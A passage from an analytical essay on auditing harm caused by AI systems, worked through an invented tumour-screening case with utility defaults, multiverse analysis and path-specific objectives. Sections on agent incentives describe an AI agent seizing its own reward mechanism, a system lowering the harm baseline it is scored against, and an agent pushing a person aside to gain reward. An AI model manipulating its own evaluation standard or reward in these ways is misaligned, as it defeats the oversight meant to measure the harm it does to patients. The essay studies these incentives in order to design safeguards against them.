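Suppose, with invented numbers, that death has a utility of 0.1 and survival after surgery has a utility of 0.8. The family sets the default utility d at 0.8. The hospital sets it at 0.1, arguing that nobody can expect treatment for a tumour that the best available method did not find. The two sides also disagree about which alternatives the model should include. Under the policy, a patient whose scan the system reads as clear goes home, so a model limited to the policy contains no alternative to what happened. The family wants the model to include surgery.

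| Alternatives in the model | d = 0.1 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the policy allows | No harm | No harm |
| Surgery as well | No harm | Harm |

When d is 0.1, H1 fails because the actual utility is not below the default. When only the policy's options are considered, H2 fails because nothing better is available. In the remaining cell, the actual utility of 0.1 is below the default of 0.8 and surgery would have led to 0.8, so all three conditions hold and the harm is strict.

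Beckers and colleagues say one can model the dispute as a disagreement about the default. The table shows that it is also a disagreement about the alternatives, since the hospital's argument about its policy succeeds even if we accept the family's default. To prove harm, the family must show both that surgery belongs in the comparison and that the patient could expect something better than death from an undetected tumour, so the hospital only has to defeat one of these claims.

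The hospital's argument about the default is the weaker of its two. If the system finds 95 per cent of operable tumours and every operation succeeds, the average outcome for patients with such tumours under the hospital's policy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. If doctors find 90 per cent, the average for their patients is 0.73. Both figures are far above the flip point of 0.1. By the formula in *Quantifying Harm*, the harm is 0.665 with the system's average as the default, 0.63 with the doctors' average and 0.7 with the family's default, so the choice among these three hardly matters.

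The argument about alternatives also has a gap, because it depends on which event the family blames. If they blame the decision to use the system, the policy rules out the alternative. If they blame the system's misreading of the scan, the alternative is a correct reading. The policy is to operate when the system reports a tumour, so surgery is then possible and the top right cell changes to harm. The hospital might answer that a correct reading was impossible because the software always reads the same scan in the same way. But an intervention overrides whatever fixed a variable's value, as it did for the lightning in the forest fire, so the software's consistency is no reason to exclude the correct reading.

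The hospital can accept that the misreading harmed this patient and still defend its policy. Out of 100 patients with operable tumours, the system misses 5 and doctors miss 10. At a default of 0.8, each miss causes a harm of 0.7, so the total harm is 3.5 under the system and 7 under the doctors.

Varying the default action gives a similar spread. Under Richens and colleagues' measure in *Counterfactual Harm*, the harm is 0 if the default is to follow the system. If the default is to have a doctor read the scan, the harm is 0.7 times the probability that the doctor would have saved her. That probability may be lower than the 90 per cent figure, because a tumour that the system missed may also be hard for doctors to see. Both sides agree that she would probably have lived, so the probability is above one half and the harm is above 0.35.

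If the definition of causation includes a normality ranking, the auditor also has to compare how normal the witness is with how normal the actual events were. For the misreading, the witness is a correct reading followed by surgery. This is more normal than what happened, since the system finds most operable tumours, so the misreading remains a cause. For the decision to use the system, the witness is a scan read by a doctor. If the hospital sends every scan to the system, a doctor's reading is statistically less normal than what happened, so the decision is not a cause. If a guideline requires a doctor to check each scan, a doctor's reading is more normal by that prescriptive norm, so the decision is a cause.

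An auditor could then report that the misreading harmed the patient unless her default was death from an undetected tumour, and that the harm was between 0.63 and 0.7 under the other default utilities. The auditor could add that the court has to decide whether a doctor's reading counts as an alternative, because whether the decision to use the system harmed her depends on it.

### What statistics can lend, and where the analogy fails

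Statisticians already report results in this way. Researchers often have several defensible choices about which measurements to use and which extreme cases to drop. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) describe such decisions as "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". They identify all the justified ways of analysing the data, display the results together and test them jointly. Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced a closely related method, multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce.

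Both methods can show which choice drives a result. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed the data from a published study and found that few alternative analyses led to a similar outcome. The length of the time period mattered most, and no analysis using periods of 7 or 15 days reached the original conclusions. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal, is an application closer to harm. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) mentions a study that estimated it under alternative baselines for the normal number of deaths.

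These methods usually display a range of numerical estimates, but a court needs a yes or a no. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) proposes a map for discrete results, which divides the possible choices into regions that each give a single result and marks the boundaries between them. The table for the tumour is a small map of this kind, with the boundary at d = 0.1 for a model that includes surgery.

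The analogy fails if anyone treats the share of cells showing harm as a measure of how convincing the family's case is. Harm appears in one of the four cells, or 25 per cent. If the auditor adds defaults of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, harm appears in four of ten cells, and the share rises to 40 per cent without any new evidence. The hospital could lower it again by proposing more sets of alternatives without surgery.

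Even in statistics, counting results across alternative analyses works only if the alternatives are equivalent. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated data on inflammation and depression in which the true effect was 0.20. They ran 1,216 analyses without asking which were justified. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27 per cent of the results were statistically significant, so a reader could easily have concluded there was no effect. After they considered each choice on its merits, only two sets of six analyses remained.

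They sort choices into three types. In Type E, the options are equivalent and researchers can pool the results. In Type N, there are good reasons to prefer some options, and the rest do not belong in the same analysis. In Type U, nobody knows which option is better, and researchers should examine the results separately. The choice between default utilities of 0.765 and 0.8 is close to Type E, because it changes the harm by only 0.035. The choice between 0.1 and 0.8 is not, because it changes the question from how the patient compares with people whose tumours nobody finds to how she compares with people who have surgery.

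The simulation also had a true effect that a better analysis could approach. There is no such fact about which disputed default is correct, so averaging the cells does not estimate anything. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a dispute among statisticians, prompted partly by a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, about whether to interpret a multiverse through its specifications or its estimates. Scholars tend to favour the specifications, although *IPMAN* argues that the usual graphs make them hard to follow. For harm, one should always report which defaults lead to which verdict, and the court then has to give reasons for the default it chooses.

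### Tracing the influence on each default

A default that passes the first test may still be one the defendant could have influenced. To check, the auditor draws a causal graph of the case, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and looks for a path from the defendant's conduct to each default. In the tumour case, whether such a path exists depends on the source of the default.

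| Source of the default | Path from the hospital or its system |
|---|---|
| A national guideline that predates the system | None |
| The hospital's written policy | The hospital writes it |
| The average outcome of its own patients | The system's readings affect who survives |
| What patients expect | The hospital's publicity and results shape expectations |

A path from an agent's conduct to the default matters more if it continues to something the agent gains from. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from a graph which variables an agent may have an incentive to control, and so which ones need extra protection. Its example is an AI agent that might take control of its own reward mechanism. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the term "instrumental control incentive" and likens it to an intention. For a single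 decision, the graph allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's reward. If a developer penalises harm in training, every default already has a path to the reward, so any path from the system's conduct to the default meets this condition.

The third row of the table shows how much this can matter. Let p be the proportion of operable tumours that the system finds. The average outcome is then d = 0.1 + 0.7p, and the harm to each patient whose tumour it misses is d − 0.1 = 0.7p. Per 100 such patients, the total harm is

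100 × (1 − p) × 0.7p = 70p(1 − p).

The total harm is 3.325 whether the system finds 95 per cent of the tumours or only 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent the many patients it misses are hardly worse off than the average. A developer who penalised harm measured against this default would give a nearly useless system the same penalty as a very good one.

The graph shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. A system may also change a default as a side effect, without gaining anything from it. An auditor should therefore record every path to a default, including those that do not lead to a reward.

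### Freezing the default

The simplest remedy is to fix the default at a date before the agent could affect it. If doctors found 90 per cent of operable tumours in the year before the hospital installed the system, d stays at 0.73. Each missed tumour then causes a harm of 0.63, however many others the system misses. A system that finds 95 per cent of tumours causes a total harm of 3.15 per 100 patients, and one that finds 5 per cent causes 59.85. Nothing done now can change the earlier year's figures, but somebody still has to choose the date, and a hospital might prefer one after the system had begun to lower detection rates.

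The main objection to a frozen default is that it becomes outdated. Suppose other hospitals adopt a better operation that raises survivors' utility to 0.95, while this one keeps using the old operation, which gives 0.8. Its patients' utility is still above the frozen default of 0.73, so H1 fails and the hospital counts as doing them no harm, although they could have had the better operation. A default that has become too high causes less trouble when the old standard is no longer achievable, because H2 requires a better alternative in the model.

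A frozen default can also entrench an injustice. Suppose that in the chosen year doctors found 90 per cent of the tumours in a rich district and only 60 per cent in a poor one. With separate defaults, d is 0.73 for the rich district and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 for the poor one. Missing a tumour counts as a harm of 0.63 in the rich district and 0.42 in the poor one. A system that tries to minimise harm would therefore have a reason to look harder for tumours in the rich district, which already had the better service. Giving both districts a default of 0.73 removes that reason. But the shared default relies on a prescriptive norm, that patients in both districts are owed the same care, which cannot be derived from the chosen year's records.

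### An independent standard-setter

A second remedy is to let somebody else set the default and revise it as circumstances change, as courts and regulators do. This keeps the default from becoming outdated and allows the standard-setter to correct an unjust one.

Independence is hard to achieve because the agent's conduct may influence whoever sets the default. Suppose a national committee bases the default on the proportion of tumours that hospitals find. If one company's system reads most of the country's scans, the tumours it misses lower that proportion. The committee could use data only from hospitals where doctors still read the scans, but there will be fewer of them as the system spreads. The auditor therefore has to trace the causes of the committee's evidence as well as the effects of its decision.

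The standard-setter may also have its own interests. A health service that pays for surgery saves money if the default is low, and the experts who understand a system best may work for the company that sells it. An outsider with no stake may know too little to set a sensible standard. But a losing party can openly raise these objections to a particular standard-setter, and would find it much harder to object to a default that emerged from a system's own results.

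### Removing the incentive

The third remedy lets the default change but removes the system's incentive to change it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed it for parts of the world they call delicate. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and if acting on it deliberately can easily damage it. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. People's expectations about what they are owed are also delicate in this sense.

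Like the path-specific measure of harm, a path-specific objective ignores some effects of an act, in this case those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer works out what state the delicate part would have been in if the agent had taken some default action, and scores the agent as if the delicate part were in that state.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short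 way.

A developer could treat the default for harm in the same way. In the tumour example, she would calculate d as the average outcome if doctors had read the scans, which is 0.73. The system could still lower the real average, but doing so would no longer improve its score.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate what the delicate part would have been.

- A policy baseline simulates what would have happened under a trustworthy policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
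- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate part usually changes.
- A fixed state keeps the delicate part as it was, which works if one expects little change.

Every version therefore needs a second default to protect the first. This is less circular than it sounds, because the second default only has to predict how the average would have moved, not settle what a patient is owed. But whoever chooses the trustworthy policy can still influence the verdict. A fixed state also has the same weakness as a frozen default. If the designer resets the state to the current value at each decision, a default that has already fallen becomes the new starting point.

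The more serious objection is that a recommender can still influence users' preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues. All three versions of the method reduced the change in users' preferences by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, even when a recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had tried as a remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

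The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues think that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but that stability is hard to prove. Expectations about service are probably less stable, since customers who often have to wait will come to expect it, whether or not the assistant benefits.

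The method is also hard to apply in practice. Someone has to draw the causal graph correctly and decide which parts of the world are delicate, a choice Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effect, except within a single step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The method applies only to agents that somebody trains. A court cannot retrain a hospital's managers, though the hospital could stop paying bonuses that depend on a default the managers control.

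The remedies work better together than alone. In the tumour case, a committee could set d from results at hospitals where doctors read the scans and revise it every few years, and the developer could train the system against the committee's figure between revisions. The default would then be at most a few years out of date. This requires enough hospitals to keep using doctors. If the system replaces them everywhere, the committee will have to decide what patients are owed without current data on how doctors perform.
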